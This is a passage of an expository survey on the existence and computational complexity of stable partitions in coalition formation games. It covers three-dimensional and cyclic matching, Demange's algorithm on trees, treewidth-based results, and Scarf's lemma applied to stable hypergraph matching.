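Ng and Hirschberg proved that deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete. They reduce from three-dimensional matching, a version of exact cover in which every triple contains one element from each of three sets. Their game includes six players whose preferences force M1, W1 and D1 to form a family in every stable partition, although W1 and D1 both rank this family last. Any other man who prefers W1 and D1 to his own companions could therefore form a blocking family with them. A stable partition must give every other man companions he ranks above W1 and D1, and the rankings make this possible only if some of the triples cover every element exactly once.

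The problem is also NP-complete when any three players can form a group, as when students divide into teams of three. In the reduction, each player's list starts with their ranking from the three-sided game, followed by all other pairs.

The problem remains easy when men care first about the woman in their family and women care first about the man, as in a model by Danilov. We can run deferred acceptance once to match men with women, then again to match the couples with dogs, using the man's preferences for each couple. A blocking family cannot contain a man and a woman from different couples, because they would have blocked the first matching. It cannot contain an existing couple either, because the couple and the dog would have blocked the second matching.

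### Knuth's cyclic version

Ng and Hirschberg attribute a simpler version of the problem to Knuth. Men care only about the woman in their family, women only about the dog, and dogs only about the man. A family blocks a partition if the man prefers its woman to his own, the woman prefers its dog to her own, and the dog prefers its man to its own.

For years, every result suggested that a stable partition always exists. Boros and colleagues proved it for up to three players of each kind, and Eriksson and colleagues proved it for four and conjectured it for any number. Pashkovich and Poirrier confirmed it for five with a computer search. Woeginger listed the general case among the hardest open problems in his survey.

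Lam and Plaxton (2019) disproved the conjecture in *On the Existence of Three-Dimensional Stable Matchings with Cyclic Preferences* and showed that deciding whether a stable partition exists is NP-complete. *Three-Dimensional Popular Matching with Cyclic Preferences* (2021) describes their result as settling the conjecture.

Lam and Plaxton started from a version in which players can refuse some companions. Biró and McDermid had already proved that this version is NP-complete and found an example with six players of each kind and no stable partition. To reproduce the effect of refusals in a game where everyone ranks every possible companion, Lam and Plaxton gave each original player a group of additional players, whom he ranks just below the companions he originally accepted. If he cannot get an acceptable companion, stability forces his whole family to come from this group, which has the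 same effect as leaving him single.

The construction makes the game 15 times larger, so Biró and McDermid's example becomes a game with 90 players of each kind. In *Instances of small size with no weakly stable matching for three-sided problem*, Lerner (2021) reduced this number to 20 by finding smaller starting examples and using fewer additional players. The smallest counterexample therefore has between 6 and 20 players of each kind. Such games may be rare, since Pittel proved that with random rankings the average number of stable partitions grows at least as fast as n²(ln n)².

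### Coalitions of at most three friends

Much simpler preferences can make coalitions of three manageable. In *Coalition Formation with Bounded Coalition Size*, Levinger, Hazon and colleagues (2024) consider travellers who share cars with limited seats. Friendship is mutual, and each player wants as many friends as possible in his coalition. Nobody minds being with non-friends, so without a size limit everyone could form one coalition.

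If coalitions can have at most three members, a core stable partition always exists. The algorithm of Levinger and colleagues starts with everyone alone and repeats these steps:

1. Find a blocking coalition of two or three players. If there is none, stop.
2. Form this coalition and leave the players' former companions together without them.
3. If the new coalition is a triangle of mutual friends, set its members aside permanently.

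Each member of a triangle has two friends in his coalition, the most possible in a coalition of three, so he will never want to leave. To show that the algorithm stops, Levinger and colleagues add up the number of friends each player has in his coalition. Every step either raises this total by at least 2 or forms a triangle. The total cannot exceed 2|E|, where |E| is the number of friendships, and each triangle removes three of the n players, so the algorithm takes at most |E| + n/3 steps.

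The total alone would not be enough. Suppose 1 and 2 are friends, as are 3 and 4, and 5 and 6, while 1, 3 and 5 are also friends of one another. The algorithm may first form the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, with a total of 6. Players 1, 3 and 5 then form a triangle, leaving 2, 4 and 6 each on their own. The total is still 6, all of it from the triangle, but the algorithm can now ignore the triangle.

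The strict core can be empty even in these games. If four players are all friends and coalitions can have at most three members, at least one player is always in a coalition of fewer than three. That player can form a coalition of three with two of the others, who then have at least as many friends in their coalition as before.

Friendships of different strengths make the core harder to find. If players add up positive, symmetric values for their companions, the core can be empty when coalitions are limited to three players, and Levinger and colleagues proved that deciding whether a core stable partition exists is NP-hard for every limit of three or more. They reduce from a problem in which players form triples and prefer companions who are closer to them. Such preferences guarantee a stable matching when players form pairs, but deciding whether a stable partition into triples exists is NP-complete.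 The reduction gives closer players higher values for each other, chosen so that any two companions are worth more than one. For a limit k above three, it adds groups of k − 3 players who want to stay together, which leaves exactly three places in each group for the original players.

Limiting only the size of blocking coalitions gives a similar boundary. *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* (2024) allows coalitions of any size in the partition and uses symmetric values that can be negative. If only coalitions of up to two players can block, a stable partition always exists and an algorithm finds one in polynomial time. For every fixed size limit of three or more, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

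For friendships of equal strength, it still appears to be unknown whether the core can be empty when coalitions can have four or more members. The proof for coalitions of up to three does not extend. Suppose four players leave four separate pairs and form a ring in which each is friends with both neighbours but not with the player opposite. Each gains a friend and each former partner loses one, so the total number of friendships within coalitions stays the same. The algorithm cannot set the ring aside either, because its members could still gain by joining a coalition where each has three friends.

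Levinger and colleagues tested a coalition size limit of five on more than 100 million random 30-player graphs. They let randomly chosen blocking coalitions form until none was left, and started again if the process kept returning to the same partitions. They found a core stable partition in every game and had to restart in only 33.

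## Players arranged on a tree or a sparse graph

We can limit which players can form a coalition together, instead of limiting the size of coalitions. In a communication graph, a line joins two players who are in direct contact. A group can form a coalition only if it is connected, meaning that any two members are linked directly or through other members. Partitions then consist of connected coalitions, and only connected coalitions can block. For example, if three political parties are ordered from left to right and only neighbours are in direct contact, the left and the right cannot govern together without the centre.

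Demange (2004), in *On Group Stability in Hierarchies and Networks*, proved that if the communication graph is a tree (a connected graph without cycles), a core stable partition exists for any preferences the players have over connected coalitions. Demange offered this as a reason why hierarchies are so common, because they avoid instability by allowing only certain groups to block.

By contrast, on any graph with a cycle, some preferences leave the core empty. Number the players on the cycle from 1 to k, and consider the coalitions 12, 23 and {3, 4, …, k, 1}. Player 1 prefers 12 to the long coalition, player 2 prefers 23 to 12, and player 3 prefers the long coalition to 23. The other members of the long coalition like it best, and everyone would rather be alone than in any coalition not mentioned here. This is the three-player game from the first section with one pair replaced by a longer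 coalition, and its core is empty for the same reason.

In *The strategy structure of some coalition formation games*, Demange (2006) calls three coalitions a Condorcet triple if any two of them overlap but no player belongs to all three. Connected coalitions on a tree never form such a triple. If any two of three connected coalitions overlap, one player can be chosen from each of the three overlaps, and the paths between these players all pass through some common player. Each coalition contains two of the chosen players and therefore the whole path between them, so the common player belongs to all three coalitions. The absence of Condorcet triples is not enough to prove that the core is non-empty, but Demange also gave an algorithm that constructs a core stable partition.

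### Demange's algorithm

The algorithm starts by choosing any player as the root of the tree. A player's subtree consists of himself and everyone whose path to the root passes through him. Igarashi, Sliwinski and Zick (2018), in *Forming Probably Stable Communities with Limited Interactions*, describe the procedure for hedonic games in terms of a guaranteed coalition Bᵢ for each player i:

1. Work from the leaves up to the root. For each player i, the candidates are i alone and every connected coalition within his subtree that contains him and that each other member j likes at least as much as Bⱼ. Let Bᵢ be the candidate that i likes best.
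2. Add the root's guaranteed coalition to the partition and remove its members.
3. The remaining players form separate subtrees. For each one, add the guaranteed coalition of its top player, remove the members, and continue until nobody is left.

Suppose four players stand on a path in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, with player 1 as the root. Each player's subtree then consists of that player and everyone with a higher number.

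| Player | Acceptable coalitions, best first | Guaranteed coalition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123, 12, alone | 12 |
| 2 | 234, 12, 23, 123, alone | 23 |
| 3 | 23, 123, 234, 34, alone | 34 |
| 4 | 34, alone | alone |

The game has no top coalition to remove first. Demange's algorithm starts with player 4, who has nobody below him and so can guarantee himself only the coalition in which he is alone. Player 3 can get coalition 34, because player 4 prefers it to being alone.

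Player 2 would like 234, but player 4 would rather be alone. Player 2's next choice, 12, lies outside his subtree. He can have 23, because player 3 prefers it to 34. Player 1 would like 123, but player 2 prefers his guaranteed coalition 23. Player 1 can have 12, because player 2 prefers it to 23.

The algorithm now reads off the partition, starting from the root. It adds 12, which leaves player 3 at the top of the remaining path, and then adds 34, giving {12, 34}. Player 2 was guaranteed the coalition 23, but he gets 12, which he likes better.

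Every player always likes his final coalition at least as much as his guaranteed one. Now suppose a coalition X blocks the partition, and let i be its highest member. The other members strictly prefer X to their final coalitions, and therefore to their guaranteed ones, so X was a candidate when the algorithm chose Bᵢ. But i also prefers X to Bᵢ, which contradicts the choice of Bᵢ as his best candidate.

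The choice of root can change the algorithm's output. Suppose three players are on a path. Player 1 ranks 12 first, then 123, then being alone. Player 2 ranks 123 first, then 12, then being alone. Player 3 prefers only 123 to being alone. With player 1 as the root, the algorithm outputs {12, 3}. With player 3 as the root, it outputs {123}. Both partitions are core stable.

As with common rankings, breaking ties in favour of larger coalitions also makes the partition individually stable, as Igarashi and Elkind showed in *Hedonic Games with Graph-restricted Communication*.

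### Paths and stars

Each connected group has exactly one highest member, so the algorithm considers each group once, when searching for that player's guaranteed coalition. Igarashi and Elkind observed that the running time is therefore polynomial in the number of connected groups, provided the algorithm can query which of two coalitions a player prefers.

On a path, a connected group is a run of consecutive players, so there are n(n + 1)/2 connected groups, or 465 with 30 players. In a star, one central player is linked to each of the others, and there are no other links. Any set of outer players is connected once the centre joins it, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups containing the centre, or more than half a billion with 30 players. More generally, a tree with ℓ leaves has at least 2^ℓ connected groups, because removing any set of leaves keeps the rest connected.

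Although every game on a tree has a core stable partition, Igarashi and Elkind proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one for symmetric enemy-oriented games on a star unless P = NP. They take any friendship graph and add a centre who is friends with everyone. Outer players can be together only if the centre is with them, so the centre's coalition determines the partition. Everyone in that coalition wants as many members as possible without any enemies. The partition is therefore core stable exactly when the centre is with a maximum clique of the original graph. Finding such a clique is NP-hard, just as it was when every coalition could form.

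An individually stable partition is easier to find. Igarashi and Elkind gave an algorithm that finds one on any tree, including a star, using on the order of n⁴ comparisons. It also works from the leaves to the root, but without examining every connected group. Each player can stay alone or join the coalition of a player directly below him if its members accept him, and he takes the option he likes best. Players just below the resulting coalition can then join it if they gain and all its members agree.

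Their results for paths and stars compare as follows:

| Stability notion | Path, any preferences | Star, additively separable preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Core | always exists, polynomial to find | always exists, NP-hard to find |
| Strict core | may not exist, complexity left open | may not exist, NP-hard to decide |
| Nash | may not exist, polynomial to decide | may not exist, NP-complete to decide |
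| Individual | always exists, polynomial to find | always exists, polynomial to find |

The strict core can be empty even on a path. As in approve-or-reject games, this can happen when the centre party likes the left and the right equally, but those two refuse to govern together.

Igarashi and colleagues avoid the exponential search by accepting a weaker guarantee. Their version of Demange's algorithm uses only a random sample of coalitions and their members' rankings of them. Each player's guaranteed coalition is the best candidate in the sample. With (n/ε) log(n/δ) samples, the algorithm has probability at least 1 − δ of finding a partition that is rarely blocked, meaning that a new coalition drawn in the same way blocks it with probability less than ε. For 30 players and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 3,839 samples. The partition may still have blocking coalitions, but the sampling procedure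 rarely draws them. The method works on every tree, and Igarashi and colleagues proved that no method can give this guarantee for all games on a graph with a cycle.

### How the input affects the difficulty

Finding a core stable partition on a star is difficult only if the preferences distinguish between exponentially many coalitions. In group activity selection, players choose both an activity and companions, but care only about the activity and the number of participants. If several groups can do the same activity, a core stable assignment always exists on a tree. *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* (2017) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one. Its pass from the leaves to the root takes on the order of n³p queries about preferences, where p is the number of activities.

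On a star, for example, the algorithm can check whether the centre can do a given activity in a group of k by counting the outer players who would accept that activity and group size. If there are at least k − 1, any k − 1 of them will do. The algorithm has to test only np combinations of activity and size, instead of 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions.

Biró, Csáji and Schlotter (2025), in *Stable Hypergraph Matching in Unimodular Hypergraphs*, study games whose input lists the allowed coalitions, each of them connected in the same tree. The list is then a subtree hypergraph. One of their examples is a firm whose organisation chart is a tree and whose possible projects each need a connected part of it. If players rank the listed coalitions without ties, this recursive algorithm finds a core stable partition:

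1. Choose a listed coalition F whose highest member, t, is as far from the root as possible.
2. Delete F and every coalition that t ranks below F.
3. Apply the same procedure to the remaining list.
4. If t has no coalition in the result, add F.

When the list is empty, the recursion stops, and anyone without a coalition at the end stays alone.

In the four-player example, the list contains 12, 23, 34 and 123. It omits 234 because player 4 would not accept it. The algorithm first chooses 34, whose highest member is player 3. Player 3 prefers 23 and 123 to 34, so the algorithm deletes only 34. It then chooses 23 and deletes both 23 and 123, because player 2 ranks 123 below 23. Only 12 is left, so it chooses 12 last. The algorithm then goes through its choices in reverse order. It adds 12, skips 23 because player 2 already has a coalition, and adds 34 because player 3 does not have one yet.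 The result is again {12, 34}.

Step 4 never creates an overlap. Every other coalition still on the list when the algorithm chooses F has a highest member at least as close to the root as t. Any of these coalitions that shares a player with F must therefore contain t, so if t is free, all of F's members are free. The deleted coalitions cannot block the result because, as in Demange's algorithm, t ends up either in F or in a coalition he prefers to F. Each round deletes at least one coalition, so the running time is polynomial in the length of the list.

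This is consistent with the result for stars because the inputs have different lengths. A symmetric enemy-oriented game with 30 players needs only 435 yes-or-no entries, one for each pair. If all 29 outer players are friends, the list of acceptable coalitions on the star has more than half a billion entries. An algorithm that takes polynomial time in the length of this list can take exponential time in the number of players. The algorithm is also consistent with Csáji's PPAD-completeness result from the first section, which concerns lists whose coalitions need not be connected in any tree.

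Even when the possible coalitions are listed, small changes to the problem make it hard. Biró and colleagues proved that finding a core stable partition that contains a particular coalition is NP-hard, even if every two listed coalitions are either disjoint or nested. If players can belong to several coalitions at once, a stable solution may not exist. Deciding whether one does is NP-hard even if the tree is a star, only one player can belong to more than one coalition, and no coalition has more than four members.

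### Additively separable games with few non-zero values

In an additively separable game, the values define a graph in which a line joins two players if their value for each other is not zero. Here any coalition may form, but it is enough to consider connected ones, because a disconnected coalition can split into its connected parts without changing anyone's total. In the games on stars in the previous subsections, by contrast, players without a direct line of communication could still like or dislike each other.

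If values are symmetric and their graph is a tree, we can easily find a core stable partition by removing the edges with negative values and putting the players who are still connected into the same coalition. Two members of a coalition cannot have a negative value for each other, because the edge between them would complete a cycle. Each player therefore gets all their positive values and none of their negative ones, so nobody can do better.

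Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis showed in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth* that checking whether a given partition is core stable takes linear time when the players form a tree. Their algorithm works from the leaves to the root and computes the most each player could get from a coalition within his subtree whose other members all gain. The coalition includes a player directly below him if their value for each other is positive and, added to the most that player could get from his own subtree, exceeds what that player has now. The partition is unstable if any player could get more than he has now.

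For example, suppose players a, b, c and d form a path, with values of 2 between a and b, 3 between b and c, and 2 between c and d. In the partition {ab, cd}, each player gets 2. With b as the root, d would not gain by joining c in a new coalition, since he would still get 2. Player c would therefore get nothing from d, but would get 3 by joining b. Player a would not gain by joining b, so b would also get 3. Both b and c would get more than their current 2, so the algorithm finds the blocking coalition bc.

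Many graph problems that are easy on trees stay easy on graphs that resemble trees. Treewidth measures this resemblance. A tree decomposition arranges sets of players, called bags, in a tree so that:

- every player is in at least one bag,
- any two players joined by a line share a bag, and
- the bags that contain a given player are connected in the tree.

The width of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of a graph is the smallest width of any of its decompositions. A tree with at least one line has treewidth 1, because each bag can consist of two neighbours. A cycle of four players has treewidth 2, with bags {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. If all n players have non-zero values for one another, the treewidth is n − 1.

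A vertex cover is a set of players that includes at least one end of every line. The centre of a star is a vertex cover by itself. Requiring a small vertex cover is stricter than requiring a small treewidth, since a path has treewidth 1 but needs about half its players in a vertex cover.

Even a vertex cover of two players can make it coNP-complete to check whether a partition is core stable. Hanaka and colleagues reduce from the partition problem for numbers, which asks whether some of a list of positive whole numbers add up to exactly half the total. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, their game has three players v₁, v₂ and v₃, and four further players x, x′, y and y′, with these values:

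- Players x and x′ have value 9 for each other, y and y′ have value 3, and x and y have value 6.1.
- Player x has values 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1 with v₁, v₂ and v₃.
- Player y has values −1, −2 and −3 with them.

The partition to check consists of {x, x′}, {y, y′} and each of the other three players alone. Players x and y can leave together only if they bring some of these three. Player x needs more than 9, so the numbers of the players they bring must add up to at least 3. Player y needs more than 3, so the sum can be at most 3. Player v₃'s number is 3, half the total, so the coalition {x, y, v₃} blocks the partition, giving 9.2 to x, 3.1 to y and 0.1 to v₃.

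The difficulty comes from values with many digits. If the values are small, checking whether a partition is core stable takes polynomial time for any fixed treewidth. The algorithm moves through the tree decomposition and records, for each bag, which players join the possible blocking coalition and how much they have gained so far.

Deciding whether a core stable partition exists is harder. Hanaka and colleagues proved that the problem remains Sigma-2-p-complete for graphs with a vertex cover of 12 players, which means that all the other players have value zero for one another.

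The problem becomes more manageable if we also limit the maximum degree, the largest number of lines at any one player. Peters had shown that for any fixed treewidth and degree, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of players, but his proof relied on a general theorem of logic and gave no explicit algorithm. With treewidth w and maximum degree Δ, the algorithm of Hanaka and colleagues takes time

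2^(2^(O(Δw))) · n^(O(1)),

where O(·) hides constant factors. It translates the game into a formula with two sets of variables. One set records which players who share a bag are in the same coalition, and the other records who joins a possible blocking coalition. The question is whether some setting of the first set leaves no blocking coalition for any setting of the second.

This double exponential growth soon makes the algorithm impractical. 2^(2^k) is 256 for k = 3, 65,536 for k = 4, and more than 10¹⁹ for k = 6. Hanaka and colleagues also showed that a substantially better dependence on treewidth is unlikely, even if the degree and the values are bounded by constants. They assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed conjecture that deciding whether a Boolean formula with at most three literals per clause is satisfiable takes exponential time in the number of variables.

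The proof represents a formula by a game of small treewidth. It numbers the clauses in binary, which takes about log n bits for a formula with n variables. For each bit, the game has two rings of players, and a blocking coalition must contain exactly one of them. The rings it contains therefore give the number of one clause. The partition represents a setting of the variables, and the coalition blocks it exactly when this setting makes the clause false. The treewidth grows only in proportion to log n, so an algorithm with less than double exponential dependence on treewidth would solve the original formula in less than exponential time.

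### Blocking coalitions of limited size

If values are symmetric and only coalitions of up to k players can block, a stable partition is easy to find for k = 2, but deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for every fixed k ≥ 3. The algorithm for k = 2 repeatedly pairs the two remaining players with the highest positive value for each other, much like the algorithm that pairs the closest players.

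For k = 3, the six-player game of Aziz, Brandt and Seedig already has no stable partition. Its blocking coalitions 123, 345 and 156 have three members, and any player whose total value is negative can block alone. Hanaka and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-complete even if the values and the number of lines at each player are below fixed limits.

Checking a given partition by testing every coalition of up to k players takes about nᵏ time, which quickly becomes slow as k grows. Hanaka and colleagues showed that the exponent of n probably has to depend on k, even if every non-zero value is 1, because the problem is at least as hard as finding a clique of k players. They suggest limiting both k and the treewidth, which might make the problem easier, since it is still hard when only one of them is small.

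## Stable partitions from Scarf's lemma

When the listed coalitions are connected in a tree, an algorithm can build a core stable partition directly. A more general method first lets players divide their time between several coalitions. A stable division of time exists for every list of coalitions and all preferences. For some lists, whatever the preferences, there is a stable division in which each player spends all his time in one coalition, and this is a core stable partition.

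The setting is stable hypergraph matching, which is core stability with only the listed coalitions allowed. Players rank their coalitions without ties and rank being alone last. A matching is now a set of listed coalitions that do not overlap, with everyone outside them alone. It is stable if no listed coalition blocks it.

Biró and Fleiner's *Fractional solutions for capacitated NTU-games, with applications to stable matchings* gives an example with six players, A to F. They can play bridge (A, B, C and D), poker (C, D and E) or two games of chess (B with C, and D with F). B ranks bridge above chess, C ranks poker first, then bridge, then chess, and D ranks bridge first, then poker, then chess. The other three can each play only one game. If C, D and E play poker, the partition is stable, because C will not leave for bridge or chess and D will not leave for chess. Bridge is also stable,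 because D will not leave for poker. The two games of chess are not stable, because A, B, C and D would all rather play bridge.

### Dividing time between coalitions

We give each listed coalition e a weight w(e) ≥ 0, the share of time its members spend in it. In a fractional matching, the weights of the coalitions containing any one player add up to at most 1, and that player spends the rest of the time alone.

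A member v of coalition e refuses to spend more time in e if the coalitions he ranks at least as high as e already fill his time:

Σ w(f) = 1, summed over all f that contain v and that v ranks at least as high as e.

He then spends no time in any worse coalition that he could give up for e. A fractional matching is stable if every listed coalition has a member who refuses it in this sense. If every weight is 0 or 1, this is ordinary stability.

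The three-player game from the first section has no core stable partition. If each pair has weight ½, however, the result is a fractional stable matching:

| Coalition | Who refuses it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| ab | b | he spends ½ in bc, which he prefers, and ½ in ab |
| bc | c | he spends ½ in ac, which he prefers, and ½ in bc |
| ac | a | he spends ½ in ab, which he prefers, and ½ in ac |

The other member of each pair would like to spend more time in it. Player a would rather spend all his time with b, but b would then have to give up time with c. Nobody wants to be alone, because each player's time is already filled by the two pairs he belongs to.

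Some games need smaller fractions. Biró and Fleiner give an example that adds players D, E and F to a cycle of A, B and C. The larger coalitions are ABD, BCE and ACF, and A, B and C rank them in the same cyclic way as before. D, E and F each like their larger coalition best. They can also form pairs with one another, and their preferences over these pairs form a second cycle. In the only fractional stable matching, the three larger coalitions have weight ½. D, E and F each split their remaining ½ equally between their two pairs, so each pair has weight ¼. Adding more cycles produces weights as small as 2⁻ⁿ with 3n players.

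### Scarf's lemma

The economist Herbert Scarf proved his lemma in 1967 as part of a proof that a large class of cooperative games has a non-empty core. In terms of coalitions, it guarantees a division of time in which every coalition has a member who refuses to spend more time in it. The general statement concerns a matrix A of non-negative numbers, with n rows and m columns and no column of zeros, and a vector b of n positive numbers. Each row i has a strict ranking of the columns j with aᵢⱼ > 0. The lemma states that the set of solutions to

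Ax ≤ b, x ≥ 0

has a corner x such that, for every column j, some row i meets three conditions:

- aᵢⱼ > 0.
- Row i of Ax ≤ b holds with equality.
- Every column k with aᵢₖxₖ > 0 is at least as high as j in the ranking of row i.

A corner is a solution that does not lie strictly between two other solutions.

*On a lemma of Scarf* (Aharoni and Fleiner, 2001) uses the lemma to prove that every instance of stable hypergraph matching has a fractional stable matching. To derive this from the version of the lemma above, let the rows be the players and the columns the listed coalitions, with aᵢⱼ = 1 if player i belongs to coalition j and 0 otherwise, and let every entry of b be 1. Then x is a fractional matching. By the lemma, every coalition j has a member i who spends all his time in coalitions he ranks at least as high as j, and who therefore refuses j.

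Scarf's proof also gives a procedure for finding the corner. The procedure treats each player alone as a coalition and keeps two sets, W and R, each with as many coalitions as there are players.

- W determines the weights. There is exactly one way to divide everyone's time among the coalitions in W, and no weight is negative.
- R concerns the rankings. No coalition is better for every player than the worst coalition in R is for him. For this comparison, each player's ranking also includes coalitions he does not belong to, placed above all those he does.

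If W and R are the same set, the weights form a fractional stable matching. To see why, take any coalition e. Some player i ranks it no higher than the worst coalition in R. He spends all his time in coalitions from R, so he ranks each of them at least as high as e. He ranks every coalition without him above the ones he spends time in, so e must contain him, and he refuses to join it.

At the start, W contains every player alone. R replaces the first player's singleton with the larger coalition that is highest in his extended ranking. The two sets then differ in only one coalition. Chandrasekaran, Faenza and colleagues (2024), in *Scarf's Algorithm on Arborescence Hypergraphs*, describe each round as two exchanges:

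1. Add to W the coalition that is in R but not in W, and raise its weight until the weight of some other coalition in W falls to zero. Remove that coalition from W.
2. If R contains the removed coalition, remove it there too. Exactly one other coalition can take its place in R.

The procedure stops as soon as the two sets are equal. In the three-player game, it goes through these sets:

| | W | R |
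|---|---|---|
| Start | a, b, c | b, c, bc |
| After round 1 | a, c, bc | c, bc, ac |
| After round 2 | a, ac, bc | ab, ac, bc |
| After round 3 | ab, ac, bc | ab, ac, bc |

In round 1, bc rises to weight 1, and the weights of b alone and c alone both fall to zero. The tie-breaking rule removes b's singleton from W. In round 2, ac enters W with weight 0, because bc already takes up all of c's time. In round 3, ab enters. If its weight is t, then bc has weight 1 − t, ac has weight t, and a alone has weight 1 − 2t. The last weight reaches zero when t = ½, so a's singleton leaves W and the procedure ends with weight ½ on each pair.

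With a consistent rule for breaking ties, the procedure never returns to an earlier pair of sets. Each exchange has only one possible result and is reversible, so every intermediate pair has exactly one predecessor and one successor. There are finitely many pairs, so the path must end, and it can only end where W equals R. This argument defines PPAD, and it gives no polynomial limit on the path's length.

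A different method is also unlikely to be fast for all lists, because Kintali, Poplawski and colleagues (2009) proved in *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* that finding a fractional stable matching is PPAD-complete. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the problem remains PPAD-complete even if no player is in more than three coalitions, or if no coalition has more than three members.

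### When nobody has to divide his time

Whether the lemma produces a real partition depends on the corners of the matching polytope, which is the set of all fractional matchings. In the card game example, weight ⅓ on poker and ⅔ on bridge gives a fractional stable matching that is not a corner, because it lies between the two stable partitions. Aharoni and Fleiner showed that whenever a fractional stable matching is an average of several corners, each of those corners is also stable. So if all corners consist of 0s and 1s, a core stable partition exists whatever the preferences.

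If the listed coalitions are pairs, every weight at a corner is 0, ½ or 1. Aharoni and Fleiner used this to derive a theorem by Tan about the roommates problem. In a stable corner, the pairs with weight ½ form separate cycles. If a cycle has an even number of players, we can give every second pair weight 1 and drop the others, and the result is still stable. If a cycle is odd, no stable matching exists, and the same odd cycle appears in every stable corner. In the four-player roommates example, players 1, 2 and 3 form an odd cycle and player 4 is alone.

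In the marriage problem, every cycle has an even number of players because men and women alternate. All corners of the matching polytope therefore consist of 0s and 1s, so Scarf's lemma gives another proof of Gale and Shapley's theorem.

For larger coalitions, László Lovász proved that a list has only corners of 0s and 1s exactly when it is normal. Let Δ be the largest number of listed coalitions that contain any one player. A list is normal if the coalitions can be coloured with Δ colours so that overlapping ones get different colours, and if this remains true, with the new value of Δ, after deleting any number of coalitions. The list of pairs ab, bc and ac is not normal, because each player is in two pairs, so Δ is 2, but every two of the pairs overlap, so they need three colours.

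Every game with a normal list of coalitions therefore has a core stable partition. Biró and Fleiner attribute this result to Vasin and Gurvich and, independently, to Kaneko and Wooders.

In a unimodular list, the weights at a corner are whole numbers. The positive weights solve a system of linear equations, so by Cramer's rule each is a whole number divided by a subdeterminant of the table of who belongs to which coalition. This subdeterminant can only be 1 or −1 when the list is unimodular.

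This argument also works if players can belong to several coalitions, because b can contain any whole numbers. Normality alone is not enough then. Suppose the listed coalitions are 012, 023 and 013, where player 1 prefers 012 to 013, player 2 prefers 023 to 012, and player 3 prefers 013 to 023. If player 0 can join only one coalition, his favourite is stable because he refuses to leave it. If he can join two, he has no reason to refuse a second. The other three players can still join only one each, so at most one coalition can form, and another always blocks it. The list is normal but not unimodular, because the rows for players 1, 2 and 3 have determinant ±2.

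Biró and colleagues apply unimodularity to university admissions in Hungary, where students can apply for a programme that combines a degree with an internship at a company. The university and the company must both accept the student, and they may rank applicants differently. Biró and colleagues prove that a stable assignment always exists, even though universities and companies can accept many students.

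Scarf's procedure can also find a stable partition by chance when the list is not normal. This can happen when doctors are assigned to hospitals and couples apply jointly for two posts. A stable assignment may then not exist, and finding one is NP-hard. Biró and Fleiner tried the procedure on a case with eight doctors, including three couples, and eight posts, where the main methods in use failed to find the only stable assignment. The procedure gave three applications weight ½ when ties were broken one way, but found the stable assignment when they were broken another way.

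### Fast versions of Scarf's procedure

Scarf's procedure does not follow a shorter path just because a list is normal. A polynomial bound needs a tie-breaking rule suited to the list, and researchers have found such rules for two kinds of list.

The first is the marriage problem, for which *Scarf's algorithm and stable marriages* (Faenza, He and Sethuraman, 2023) gives a rule, modelled on deferred acceptance, that makes the procedure stop after polynomially many steps.

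The second kind of list comes from an arborescence, a tree of one-way links that all lead away from a root. Suppose each player owns one link, and a coalition consists of the owners of the links along a route. For example, the links might be roads leading away from a warehouse, and each coalition would own the roads on one delivery route. For n players and m listed coalitions, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found a rule that stops after at most n rounds and takes total time at most proportional to n × m.

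Their proof numbers the players and sorts the larger coalitions into blocks by highest-numbered member. Each block runs from that member's favourite coalition to his least favourite. At each stage, the separator is the player whose block contains the last of these coalitions in R. If the separator's singleton leaves R, either the procedure stops or the next separator has a higher number. This can happen at most n times.

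Unlike the rule for the marriage problem, this rule does not seem to correspond to a simpler algorithm that works directly with coalitions. It can also run on trees whose links point in different directions, but Chandrasekaran and colleagues could not prove that it is fast on those trees.

### Stable partitions as kernels

If the links of the tree can point in any direction, and every coalition is still a route that follows them, the list is a network hypergraph. The marriage problem is an example. Its links all meet at one junction, with the men's links leading in and the women's leading out, so each route through the junction pairs one man with one woman.

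Chandrasekaran and Kalathur (2026), in *Polynomial-time Stable Matching in Network Hypergraphs*, proved that a polynomial-time algorithm finds a core stable partition for every network hypergraph, using a key connection that a chatbot had found. Their algorithm translates the game into a directed graph whose nodes are the listed coalitions, instead of using Scarf's procedure. An arrow leads from coalition e to coalition f if a shared member prefers f to e, so there are arrows in both directions if shared members disagree.

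A kernel of a directed graph is a set of nodes with no arrows between them, such that every node outside the set has an arrow to a node in it. The kernels of this graph are exactly the stable matchings, as Csáji observed in 2021. The coalitions in a kernel do not overlap, because overlapping coalitions have an arrow between them. Every other coalition has an arrow to one in the kernel, so one of its members would rather stay in their current coalition.

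For example, suppose five players own the links of a small network. Links a and b lead into a junction, links c and d lead out of it, and link e continues from the end of c. The listed coalitions are the routes ace, ad, bc, bd and ce.

| Player | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| a | ad, ace |
| b | bc, bd |
| c | ace, ce, bc |
| d | bd, ad |
| e | ce, ace |

These rankings give the following arrows:

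| Overlapping coalitions | Preferences of shared members | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| ace and ad | a prefers ad | ace → ad |
| ad and bd | d prefers bd | ad → bd |
| bd and bc | b prefers bc | bd → bc |
| bc and ace | c prefers ace | bc → ace |
| bc and ce | c prefers ce | bc → ce |
| ace and ce | c prefers ace, e prefers ce | both directions |

Every coalition has an outgoing arrow, so there is no top coalition to remove first. The algorithm for subtree hypergraphs does not apply either, because the coalitions ace, ad, bd and bc form a ring in which each overlaps only its two neighbours. Connected groups in a tree cannot form such a ring.

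The graph has two kernels, {ace, bd} and {bd, ce}. In both, ad has an arrow to bd. In the first, bc and ce have arrows to ace, and in the second, bc and ace have arrows to ce. The set {ad, bc} is not a kernel, because ce has no arrow to either coalition. Players c and e would leave to form ce, since c prefers it to bc and e is alone.

### Finding a kernel efficiently

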